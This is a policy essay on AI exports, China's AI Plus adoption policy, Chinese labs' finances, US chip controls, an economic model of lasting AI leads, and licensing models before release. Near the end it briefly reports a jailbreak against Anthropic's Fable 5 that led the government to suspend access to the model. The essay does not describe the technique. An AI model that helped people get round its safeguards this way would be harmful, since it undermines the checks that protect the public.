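Price matters less here than the differences in advertised prices suggest. Suppose a million people each ask 50 questions a year, and each question uses 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. At the July 2025 prices that Wang and Siler-Evans collected, this would cost about $82,000 a year with DeepSeek R1 and $300,000 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The saving would pay for a few staff. OpenAI has since introduced a model with a lower output price than R1's in 2025, so the ministry could also find a cheap American model.

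The ministry would probably choose an open-weight model, retrain it on its own forms and ask a local firm to run it. That would keep citizens' records in the country and let the ministry change suppliers. Alibaba's Qwen3 is a natural candidate because Alibaba lists 119 languages for it, though it may work poorly in some of them. If the ministry distrusted Chinese software, it could use an American or European open-weight model that handled the language well. Financing and help with installation might decide which model it picked. It would choose a frontier model mainly if the national language were so rare that only the best models could handle it.

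### A bank that wants coding agents

A bank wants AI agents to maintain its software, and mistakes could stop customers' payments. The table uses the earlier formula to calculate the cost of a finished task from Amazon's programming results. It assumes each attempt costs $1.41 with Ergo and $14.10 with Opus 5.5.

| Cost of each check | Finished task with Ergo | Finished task with Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
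| $0 | $2.16 | $16.53 |
| $10 | $17 | $28 |
| $40 | $63 | $63 |
| $100 | $155 | $134 |

Ergo is cheaper if a check costs less than about $40, perhaps half an hour of an engineer's time. A bank with good automatic tests could therefore save a lot by using Ergo for routine changes. The formula makes Ergo look slightly better than it is, because it assumes that attempts are independent, when a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again.

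On very long jobs, however, Ergo completed only a fifth, while Opus completed three-fifths. Amazon does not give the cost of these jobs, but if Opus still cost ten times as much per attempt, it would be cheaper overall whenever checking an attempt cost more than about four times as much as running Ergo once. For ordinary programming tasks, that threshold is nearly 30 times. Reviewing a very long job can take an engineer most of a day, so the bank would usually pay for the stronger model.

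The bank would probably buy both, using a frontier agent for hard jobs and an open-weight model for routine ones, especially for code it does not want to send outside the bank. It would also want the open-weight model as a backup, since the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks in June 2026. An exporter with only a near-frontier model could win the routine work but would lose the hard jobs, for which suppliers can charge far more.

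### A Gulf state that wants a data centre

A Gulf government with plenty of money and energy that wants a large data centre is mainly buying chips, buildings and power equipment, and it can change the models that run there at any time. It would probably choose American chips, because they are the most capable and Chinese suppliers have few to spare. Luong notes that Chinese laboratories face serious shortages of computing power.

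A lead in models helps win export markets indirectly, because data centres need tenants and the frontier laboratories are among the world's largest renters of computing power. OpenAI's role in Stargate UAE helps explain why the Abu Dhabi site is so large. But local demand can fill some of the space. Microsoft estimates that 70.1 percent of the UAE's working-age population used generative AI in early 2026, the highest share in the world. A Gulf state would have little reason to stop buying American chips if American models fell four months behind.

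Finance would matter more to a poorer country that wanted the same thing. Masoud puts the total exposure of the American government's development bank at about $43.4 billion in the 2025 financial year. That is barely more than the cost of a single one-gigawatt data centre. A rival offering cheap loans could win this customer even with older chips and a weaker model.

### How near the frontier an exporter has to be

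These cases suggest that an exporter has to stay near the frontier but does not have to be at it. R1's success in early 2025 and the heavy use of small Chinese models on OpenRouter support this view. The main weakness of this view is that the buyers with the hardest jobs also pay the most. Large customers supply most of Anthropic's revenue, and many of them want the best coding agent they can get. An exporter that trails by a few months might therefore win most of the users but much less than half of the revenue. That would be enough for a government that wants other countries to depend on its technology, but not for one that wants exports to fund frontier research.

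Staying near the frontier takes much less compute than leading it. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, a developer that matches what the leader used four months ago needs about 58 percent of what the leader uses now. A developer a year behind needs 20 percent. Followers can need even less because training methods improve and they can train on the leader's outputs, which is called distillation. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months after GPT-5, and the two scored 148 and 150 on Epoch's index, a difference within the margin of error.

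Exporters that take the cheaper course of staying just behind the frontier can still speed up AI progress, even if none of them wants to lead. If the leader makes a year's worth of progress in six months, a follower that wants to stay four months behind has to speed up as well. Followers also push the leader to release new models sooner. Zhang says that a leading American model is highly profitable for only about six months before prices begin to fall.

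However, rivals can more easily share the goal of staying near than the goal of leading. The United States and China could both slow down while staying within four months of each other, but if each tried to be a year ahead, which only one could achieve, both would speed up. Governments that want to export AI without racing would do better to aim for a small gap than a large lead.

The United States also has some room to slow down. If Chinese models are about seven months behind, and an exporter can be four months behind without losing many sales outside the hardest work, American developers could lose 11 months relative to China before their exports suffered much. If they advanced at half China's speed, that would take 22 months, after which they would have to match China's pace. This period could be longer if Chinese laboratories also slowed down as they caught up, because they would have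 fewer stronger models to learn from. It could be shorter for coding agents, whose buyers would start to leave well before the 22 months were up.

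## China's deployment-first policy and its frontier labs

Beijing's main AI policy sets targets for use, and Brookings reports that Chinese policymakers are not trying to reach AGI. Advocates of adoption often cite China as proof that a large country can choose to spread AI instead of racing to AGI. But China's leading labs say they are trying to reach AGI, and they trail their American rivals at least partly because they cannot get enough chips.

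### The AI Plus policy

In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the AI Plus policy, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). Under the policy, the "penetration rate" of AI agents and new smart devices should pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. By 2035, China should have fully entered what the State Council calls an intelligent economy and smart society.

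The State Council does not explain what the percentages measure. It counts phones, computers, cars, home appliances and wearables among smart devices, so people replacing their old phones could get China much of the way to 70 percent. Many of those phones would run small models, which bring in little money for developers of large ones. Local officials have even less time, as in Chongqing, where in December 2025 the city government set targets of 70 percent by 2026 and 80 percent by 2027.

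The policy covers science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government, and cooperation with other countries. The State Council wants AI to help breed crops, assist doctors with diagnosis, plan cities and handle public-service paperwork. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, coordinates the policy. The policy's tools include public spending and procurement, "patient capital" (money from investors who can wait many years for a return), national bases where companies test applications, and rules that allow for failed trials. The State Council also encourages universities to give students course credit for contributing to open-source software.

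The text never mentions AGI or superintelligence, but it supports basic AI theory, new model architectures, Chinese AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, all of which a frontier laboratory would want. In a passage about using AI in research, the State Council also hopes that demand for new applications will lead to scientific breakthroughs.

A follow-up policy on manufacturing, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, promotes the deep use of three to five general-purpose models in factories. If factories adopted them, a few developers could collect much of what manufacturers spend on models. The share of additional sales that reaches frontier developers (λ) would then be higher than if each factory chose its own small model.

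### MiniMax's and Z.ai's accounts

MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) had to publish detailed accounts before they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI converted the main figures to dollars.

| | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $53m | $27m |
| Research compute | $142m | $183m |
| Serving compute | $38m | $9m |
| Staff | $48m | $72m |
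| Other costs | $86m | $48m |
| Total costs | $314m | $312m |
| Research compute per dollar of revenue | $2.68 | $6.78 |

Z.ai and MiniMax both spent far more on research compute per dollar of revenue than Anthropic, which spent about 91 cents in 2025, but much less in total. At their spending rates, Z.ai would have spent about $370 million in a full year and MiniMax about $190 million, compared with roughly $4.1 billion at Anthropic.

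The two Chinese companies also put a larger share of their compute spending into research, 79 percent at MiniMax and 95 percent at Z.ai, compared with about 60 percent at Anthropic and half at OpenAI in 2025. Z.ai's share was so high partly because about 85 percent of its revenue came from installing models on customers' own systems, so many customers paid the serving costs themselves. Even so, neither company was holding back on research to serve more users.

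### What the Chinese laboratories want

Z.ai's leaders said that profit was not a priority and that the company was focused on advancing AGI, according to CGTN (2026), China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences. In its 2025 results, Z.ai, whose legal name is Knowledge Atlas, gave investors a formula: "AGI Commercial Value = Upper Bound of Intelligence × Token Consumption Scale."

In that formula, the value of making a model more intelligent is proportional to how much people use it. Z.ai is a small company with an interest in sounding ambitious, but it was describing the commercial incentive that critics of adoption worry about.

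Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's main objective in AI. In September, a month after the State Council published AI Plus, he told Alibaba's cloud conference that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that his company's goal was AGI. Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in 2023 with the same goal.

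Talk of AGI helps a company attract researchers and investors, so these statements are not strong evidence on their own. Spending is stronger evidence. Z.ai's annual research and development costs rose from 84 million yuan in 2022 to 2.2 billion in 2024, a 26-fold increase, while its revenue rose about fivefold.

### Who paid for the research

AI Plus cannot have paid for the research in the table, because Z.ai's figures end two months before the State Council published the policy and MiniMax's end five weeks after it. But Chinese officials had been promoting AI adoption before then, and some of Z.ai's customers were public bodies, so earlier policies may have increased its sales.

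Even if those policies had caused every sale, the sales would have paid for little of the labs' research. Z.ai had a gross profit of about $13.5 million, which would cover 7 percent of its spending on research compute. MiniMax had at most $15 million left after paying for the compute to serve its customers, or 11 percent of its spending on research compute. MiniMax also earned most of its revenue outside China, where AI Plus would do little to increase demand.

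Z.ai's later sales do not show an obvious effect either. According to Caixin Global (2026), its 2025 revenue was 724 million yuan, up 132 percent. Subtracting the first half leaves about 533 million yuan for the second, when AI Plus came out. That was about double its revenue in the second half of 2024, whereas first-half revenue had more than quadrupled. The comparison is crude because Z.ai had very small sales at the start of 2024, and ministries had only four months to act on the new policy.

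Investors and parent companies funded the labs instead. Z.ai had raised more than 8.3 billion yuan in eight private funding rounds before its listing. MiniMax expected to raise about $490 million from its listing and planned to spend roughly 90 percent of it on research and development (Liao, 2025, *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut*). Its 2025 revenue was 539 million yuan, or about $75 million (China Daily, 2026, *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch*). High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, financed DeepSeek. Alibaba could draw on its shopping and cloud businesses, and it invested about $800 million in Moonshot in 2024.

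In mid-2026 Z.ai planned to raise much more, 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion) in Shanghai, mainly for model development. The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that the company was also seeking about $4 billion in Hong Kong. Together these sums are about 60 times Z.ai's 2025 revenue, while Anthropic's November share sales raised $1.70 for each dollar of annual revenue. Z.ai's revenue probably grew a lot in 2026, so the multiple overstates the difference, but investors were clearly paying for future sales.

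An adoption policy could still have helped by making those future sales look more likely. A government that promises 90 percent penetration for AI agents gives investors a reason to buy shares in the companies that make the models. That would count towards κ, the outside capital that sales attract, even before the sales happened. It is impossible to tell from the listings how much AI Plus contributed, because investors were also excited about AI in countries with no such policy.

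Chinese governments also invested directly. Reuters reported in March 2025 that state-backed funds in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu had put about $250 million into Z.ai, more than the company spent on research compute in the first half of the year. The state therefore helped pay for frontier research, but it did so as a shareholder and before it announced AI Plus.

### Policy or scarce chips

China's laboratories may be behind because Beijing preferred adoption, which would make China good evidence that a country can choose to stay out of the frontier race. But if they are behind because they cannot buy enough chips, China is evidence only of what happens to companies that want to race and can't. The two explanations lead to different expectations about what a laboratory would do with more chips.

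Moonshot's behaviour is consistent with a shortage of advanced chips. In July 2026 Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of using restricted Nvidia GB300 servers in Thailand, probably to train its models, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. That same month, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) described the company's plans for a model significantly larger than Kimi K3, for which it wanted more of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. A company content to serve users with a good-enough model would have had little reason to make such plans.

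The timing also suggests that AI Plus did not cause China's lag. Chinese models have trailed the frontier throughout Epoch AI's record, which starts in 2023, well before the policy. American controls on advanced chips, which date from October 2022, fit the timing better, but Chinese companies also started later and had less money.

Liang said in his 2024 interview that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. He had a wealthy hedge fund behind him, so his experience may not be typical. In October 2025, Z.ai had enough cash and credit to keep spending at its rate from the first half of that year for more than two years, so it could probably have paid for more chips too.

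It is less certain how scarce the chips were. In the SemiAnalysis newsletter *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. OpenAI's total capacity in 2025 was about 1.9 gigawatts. If the estimate is right, many restricted chips got past the controls, but many Chinese companies would have shared them, while OpenAI had its capacity to itself.

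Adoption can also slow research where chips are short. Caixin Global reports that Z.ai and MiniMax both raised their prices in 2026 because demand was strong and their computing capacity was limited. Adoption therefore probably crowds out more research (δ) in China than in the United States.

Chinese chips may ease the conflict between serving customers and training new models. Z.ai told investors that it had tuned its models to run about as efficiently on domestic chips as on the best foreign ones. If that is true, it can serve customers on Chinese chips and save the Nvidia chips it can access for training. The company has a reason to make the claim, since the United States put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025.

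### The November 2026 rule

Many Chinese companies got around the chip controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. The American rule of 19 November 2026, which requires licences for chips going to Brazil and four other countries, also targets this practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote access to avoid the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

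The rule applies to sellers and owners of advanced chips anywhere in the world. They need a licence to export, re-export or transfer the chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or certain other countries, according to law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk future export restrictions.

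"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of a chip's speed. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. A data centre at this threshold would need more than 50 years to train a model like Grok 4, on the assumptions used earlier for a one-gigawatt site. Connected data centres count as one, so a company cannot get around the limit by linking several small sites. It could still rent small, unconnected sites for experiments, which use most research compute.

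The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story that relies on unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months but expects that interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November. Measures by American companies to stop rivals from copying their models had already delayed the release, and the new rule could push it into 2027.

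The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* calls the outlook dire, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. If a laboratory's new models are always four months behind the frontier at release, it trails by an average of seven months when it releases a model every six months and ten months when it releases one a year. The country as a whole would trail by less, because several laboratories release models at different times. The lag could be longer, however, if a slower laboratory has less compute, since its new models might then be more than four months behind at release.

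Moonshot's forecast is for the worst case, in which the United States grants no licences and Moonshot finds no other supply. The people who spoke to Reuters may also have wanted to show that the rule was too harsh. But Moonshot's releases depend so heavily on foreign chips that the Chinese government's preference for adoption does not explain why the company trails.

Z.ai responded to the shortage by trying to get more out of a smaller model. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. If chips stay scarce, Chinese laboratories will have strong reasons to look for more efficiency gains like this, and American companies could copy any that the laboratories publish.

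The rule may also shift computing power from Chinese labs to American ones. The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia have been approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. The rental price of an Nvidia B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 a few weeks later. The fall may have other causes, but if Anthropic or OpenAI rents the computing power Moonshot gives up, American labs will do a good part of the research that Chinese labs no longer can.

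### Whether Beijing is also racing

Some analysts see AI Plus as part of a race for leadership. The United States Studies Centre, at the University of Sydney, treats it as a continuation of the 2017 national plan, which set the goal of making China a global AI leader by 2030. On this reading, Beijing promotes adoption now because chips are scarce and China can win in applications, while it builds the chips and clusters it would need to compete at the frontier later. State funds' investment in Z.ai fits this reading, as does AI Plus's support for models and chips.

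Local officials use the language of racing. The Beijing municipal government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026), an article about Z.ai's share listing, describes the city as "at the forefront of the global large AI model race." City governments like to boast about local companies, so this is weak evidence of what national leaders plan. Leadership by 2030 could also mean leadership in using AI, which would fit the targets in AI Plus better than a race to AGI would.

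AI Plus does not mention AGI, but this is weak evidence for either side. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan does not use the term either, and few people conclude that the United States has left the frontier race. A government that wanted to build AGI first might also prefer not to say so in a public document.

State spending is more useful evidence, and China's doesn't match what an AGI strategy would require. AI Plus has measurable targets for devices and agents but none for model capability or training compute. Nobody has found a Chinese AGI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Z.ai and MiniMax spent less on research compute in a year than Anthropic spent in two months, which would be surprising if Beijing were putting the nation's resources behind them. Beijing could be backing Alibaba, DeepSeek or Huawei more heavily, and those companies publish much less about how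 they fund their AI research.

China is reasonable evidence that a government can make adoption its main declared goal, and that this goal does not stop companies from pursuing AGI. AI Plus sets no limit on training runs, and the State Council asks for larger clusters and better models. Chinese companies were already trying to reach the frontier with investors' money, and the US government has so far done the most to slow them down.

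China's experience also does little to support the claim that adoption pays for the frontier race, because customers paid for so little of Z.ai's and MiniMax's research. That could change quickly. China's market for large language models was worth about 5.3 billion yuan (around $740 million) in 2024, and the consultancy Frost & Sullivan expects it to reach about 101 billion yuan by 2030. If AI Plus helps the market grow that much, customers will be able to pay for much more of Chinese labs' research, provided the labs can get the chips.

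## Whether a lead in adoption can become permanent

Ding's theory suggests that a country far ahead in using AI might lose its lead as others copy what worked. Or it might grow richer, spend the extra income on chips and better models, and pull further ahead every year. In that case, its lead could become more or less permanent, and states competing on adoption would have reason to want the most capable models too.

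The most careful attempt to tell these cases apart is a mathematical model by the economist Sytsma (2026) in the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*. He defines a decisive economic advantage as an early lead in AI that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance in any useful time. He does not mean military dominance, and he thinks such an advantage could still be lost.

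### The rules of the model

Sytsma imagines two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the leader's advantage in four things. Technology (T) is how good a bloc's AI is. Deployment (D) is how much AI adds to the work its economy does. Hardware (H) covers chips, data centres and power. Income (Y) is output per person. He measures each lead as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the blocs, so a lead of 0.25 means the leader is 28 percent ahead, and a lead of 4.6 means it has 100 times as much.

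With plain letters in place of his Greek ones, the rules are:

- yearly change in T = l·E − f₁·T
- yearly change in D = u·T − f₂·D − k·(D − H)
- yearly change in H = r·Y − f₃·H
- Y = T + E

E is the deployment lead that the hardware can support, which is the smaller of D and H. Learning (l) is how much wide use improves the technology, uptake (u) is how strongly better technology spreads use, and reinvestment (r) is how much extra income goes into hardware. The three f's are the rates at which leads fade as the follower catches up. The k term holds deployment back only when D is larger than H, meaning chips are short. The leader gets a head start of three to 24 months, during which outside advantages raise all three leads.

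The income rule assumes that each bloc can quickly build the factories and other capital that its productivity justifies. In a slower version, capital closes only 7 to 12 percent of the gap to that level each year. The slower pace delays the growth of the income lead, but it does not change whether the blocs diverge when hardware is plentiful.

If hardware is plentiful, the blocs diverge when l·u is greater than f₁·f₂. In that case, better AI leads to wider use, wider use improves AI, and together these effects are stronger than the follower's tendency to catch up. If hardware is scarce, the blocs diverge when l·r is greater than f₁·(f₃ − r), because the leader's income buys chips, the chips allow more use, and more use improves the technology.

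Both conditions assume that a lead in technology fades. If AI speeds up its own development faster than rivals can copy it, f₁ is negative, and the blocs diverge for all values of the other parameters within Sytsma's ranges.

### One run with numbers

In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, technology does not improve itself and leads fade quickly, but learning is very strong. He sets l and u at 0.9, all three fading rates at 0.2, k at 0.5 and r at 0.1. The head start lasts six months and adds 0.5 a year to each lead.

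A simplified version of this run starts when the head start ends, with the leader 0.25 ahead in technology, deployment and hardware. Its income lead is 0.5, so it is 65 percent richer. Deployment immediately outgrows hardware, so the condition for scarce hardware applies. The blocs diverge because l·r, at 0.09, exceeds f₁·(f₃ − r), at 0.02. The leader is four times as rich after five years, 22 times after ten, and 100 times after about 12.5.

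The table changes one number at a time.

| Version of the run | Income ratio after 1 year | Income ratio after 10 years | Reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.95 | 22 | after 12.6 years |
| Technology lead feeds itself (f₁ = −0.1) | 2.18 | over 1 million | after 6.2 years |
| Rivals copy technology faster (f₁ = 1) | 1.62 | 1.55 | never |
| Less learning from use (l = 0.1) | 1.61 | 1.38 | never |
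| Less reinvestment (r = 0.01) | 1.82 | 1.62 | never |

Sytsma's model keeps the rates constant however large the gap between countries becomes, even though no country will ever be a million times as rich as another. The model is therefore a better guide to whether a lead grows than to how large it gets.

In the run, a lead in deployment and hardware also produces a lead in technology. If the blocs start with equally good AI and the leader is ahead only in deployment and hardware, its technology is about twice as good as the follower's after five years, because it learns so much more from use. It becomes 100 times as rich as the follower in about 14 years, compared with about 22 years if it starts ahead only in technology. Sytsma similarly writes in a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, that winning the races in deployment and infrastructure may be enough.

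The result depends heavily on reinvestment. With the other numbers unchanged, the blocs diverge only if the reinvestment parameter, r, is above about 0.036. Sytsma matches his range for r to AI infrastructure spending of 0.3 to 10 percent of national output a year, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 3.6 percent, and the run's value of 0.1 represents mobilisation on a wartime scale. AI capital spending of about $1 trillion a year is 1 percent of world output, or a little over 3 percent of American output if all of it counted as American. The United States could therefore be near the threshold if learning from use is as strong as the run assumes. Nobody knows whether it is, and Sytsma writes that his ranges for learning and uptake have no empirical precedent.

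### How fast knowledge spreads

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with input values drawn at random from wide ranges. Between 39 and 62 percent of the runs reached a 100-fold income gap within 20 years, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of capital.

Those percentages depend heavily on how he drew f₁. His range runs from a technology lead that fades at 0.30 a year to one that compounds at 0.50 a year, with every value equally likely. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs therefore assumed self-improving AI, and 1,942 of these reached the 100-fold gap. In the other 1,500 or so, knowledge spread to the follower faster than the leader's technology could compound. Only 82 of those runs reached the gap, and more than half converged. The runs that diverged without reaching 100-fold ended with the leader only about 30 percent richer on average.

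The 0.50 rests on several assumptions. AI software has been improving at a rate of about 1.4 a year in natural logarithms, or doubling every six months. Sytsma supposes that automating AI research would make this four times as fast, a gain of three times the current rate. He also supposes that half of the improvement would matter to the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up would survive copying by rivals. Multiplying 3, 1.4, 0.5 and 0.25 gives 0.53, which he rounds down. If only a twentieth survived, the figure would be about 0.1.

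For the other end of the range, Sytsma relies on studies of how quickly research loses its value, which put the usual rate at about 15 percent a year. Even at his fastest rate, 0.30, a technology lead takes more than two years to halve. In the example, it would have to halve about every nine months for the blocs to converge. Open-weight models have been matching the best closed models within four to six months, which suggests faster copying. But technology in Sytsma's model includes a bloc's production methods as well as its AI models, and a car factory is harder to copy than an AI model.

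Sytsma also points out that a follower might copy faster when it is further behind, because there is more to copy. Fewer runs would then diverge, and those that did would settle at a large but finite gap. His separate paper, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026), starts from the observation that a capability becomes cheaper to reproduce once someone has demonstrated it. That helps followers reach each level the leader has passed, though the leader may have moved on by then.

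The model leaves out trade between the two blocs, which is a serious omission when assessing an adoption strategy that relies on exports. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the AI research organisation Forethought, argues that a leader probably could outgrow everyone else after AGI, but only if it began with more than half of world output and worked hard to stop its technology from spreading. Customers can copy the technology by training their own models on the answers they buy, or by taking apart chips and robots. AI companies would also compete to sell their services to foreign factories, where most of the new machines would be built. A government that wanted a permanent lead would therefore have to block many of the sales that an export strategy promotes.

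Copying might become harder once AI systems do the research. A commenter on the essay's copy on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, argued that leaks and spying would fall sharply because no human would know the important secrets. If so, f₁ could turn negative just as a lead became most valuable. But this secrecy would protect research inside a laboratory better than products already on sale.

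### The case for slow leads

On a different view of adoption, all of these runs are too fast. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. For example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but patients will still have to wait for them as long as clinical trials take years. They want to reform such institutions, so they do not treat the present pace as fixed.

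In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the invention of AI methods, the development of products and the adoption of those products each have their own speed limit. They expect the large economic effects to take decades.

Kapoor and colleagues also disagree with the most important assumption in Sytsma's simulations. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they see a widening gap between its performance on tasks a computer can check and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. If that continued, f₁ would stay positive, which would rule out most of Sytsma's runs with 100-fold gaps. Better models could overturn this result, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests.

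Their view implies that, in competition between countries, leads in deployment build slowly and a rival has time to catch up. Sytsma's measure of deployment supports this for now, because it counts human and AI labour together. Suppose two countries have equal human labour, and AI does work equal to a tenth of it in the first and a twentieth in the second. The first uses twice as much AI, but its total labour is less than 5 percent larger. If AI instead did ten times as much work as people in the first country and five times as much in the second, the first would still use twice as much AI, but its total labour would be 83 percent larger.

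Slow organisational change can also protect a lead, however, because the follower's hospitals and ministries change slowly too. Suppose hardware is plentiful, l is 0.1, u is 0.2 and technology leads fade at 0.2 a year. If deployment leads also fade at 0.2, the blocs converge. If they fade at 0.09, the slowest rate in Sytsma's range, the blocs diverge, but the gap takes about a century to double. A government could substantially reform its institutions in that time, so such a lead would hardly be permanent.

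### How rivals would read an adoption drive

Governments have to judge each other's adoption drives without knowing which view is right. An American official who shared Kapoor and colleagues' view could see China's AI Plus policy as an effort to raise productivity. The sensible response would be to improve American adoption.

An official who accepted Sytsma's model would be more worried. Sytsma writes that China could gain an advantage without frontier models by deploying AI and building infrastructure on a large scale, so export controls designed to deny it frontier capabilities may not be enough. This reasoning would lead Washington to restrict the chips used to run AI for Chinese users as well as those used to train Chinese models.

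Beijing has at least as much reason to worry, because the United States leads in hardware. In the example run, a hardware lead adds about three and a half times as much to the eventual gap as an equal lead in technology. Forethought thinks the most likely way for anyone to outgrow the world is for the United States and its allies to extend their chip controls against authoritarian countries. Washington already sells American AI packages to friendly countries and limits the chips that Chinese companies can rent abroad, and a Chinese planner would find the resemblance alarming. A planner who took the slower view could instead see the American data centres as capacity that businesses will need years to learn to use.

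Surveys contradict each other on whether China or the United States is ahead in adoption, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Even perfect figures might not help much at first in telling whether a lead will last. In the example run, the leader is 95 percent richer after one year. With a tenth of the reinvestment, it is 82 percent richer, and its lead grows for about two more years before it starts to shrink. During that time, a rival would see a widening gap in either case.

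Sytsma's results suggest that waiting is dangerous. He tested a package of measures for a follower to use against the leader, such as restricting its chips and slowing its data centre construction. If the follower waited until the leader was five times as rich, the strongest version of the package prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of simulation runs without self-improving AI, but in only 12 percent of runs with it. Weak early action generally worked better than strong late action. A government that believed this would act against a rival's adoption drive before knowing whether the drive was a threat, which would give the rival a real grievance.

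### Whether fear alone is enough

RAND compares the race to AGI to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country may speed up because it cannot be sure the other will hold back. Fear of a rival's adoption could set off the same kind of race, even if neither government was trying to build AGI.

How a government responds to the danger that a rival's lead in adoption will become permanent depends on what it thinks would reduce that danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it puts the cost of falling permanently behind at $50 trillion and the chance of this happening at 5 percent, for an expected loss of $2.5 trillion. A crash programme to build better models costs $500 billion. If the programme would halve the danger, it is worth $1.25 trillion, and the government will go ahead. If it would remove only a tenth of the danger, it is worth $250 billion, and the government will do better to spend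 the money elsewhere. This calculation leaves out the risk of accidents and the rival's reaction, both of which make the programme less attractive.

A government that feared the AI would improve itself would therefore invest in frontier research, while one that feared a rival's gradual accumulation of income and hardware would spend more on data centres, chip factories and controls on that rival's supplies. But frontier laboratories can use many of the same chips, so the second response could also speed up the frontier race, especially if capacity grew faster than users' demand for it.

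Public statements can make either fear worse. *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". His administration uses that term for all AI, so someone in Beijing planning for the worst would assume he meant both winning customers and building the most capable system.

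## Promoting adoption while limiting frontier development

A government worried about the frontier race could keep promoting AI while adding policies that weaken the link between promotion and the race. It could reduce the share of sales that reaches frontier companies (λ), limit what those companies do with the money, or make a lead of a few months less profitable. It could also negotiate with rivals so that progress in one country causes less alarm in another.

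### Testing and licensing before release

Under a licensing system, a company has to show that a new model is safe enough before selling it. The wait costs money because a leading model is highly profitable for only about six months. A one-month review that rivals didn't face would take up roughly a sixth of that period. If every company had to wait a month, nobody would fall behind and the loss would be much smaller.

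A release licence does not stop a company from training a model or using it internally. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's model research, so a company could use an unreleased model during the waiting period to help build its successor, on chips that would otherwise have served customers. Licensing releases therefore slows the adoption of new models more than it slows frontier development, the opposite of what this government would want. Requiring a licence before large training runs would slow frontier development directly.

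The United States moved towards release licensing with *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. It directs agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise any mandatory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part.

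Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) explain in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. It argued that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair, transparent process set out in law.

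Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day. Baran (2026) reports that Commerce reserved the right to bring back licence requirements if Anthropic failed to meet its obligations.

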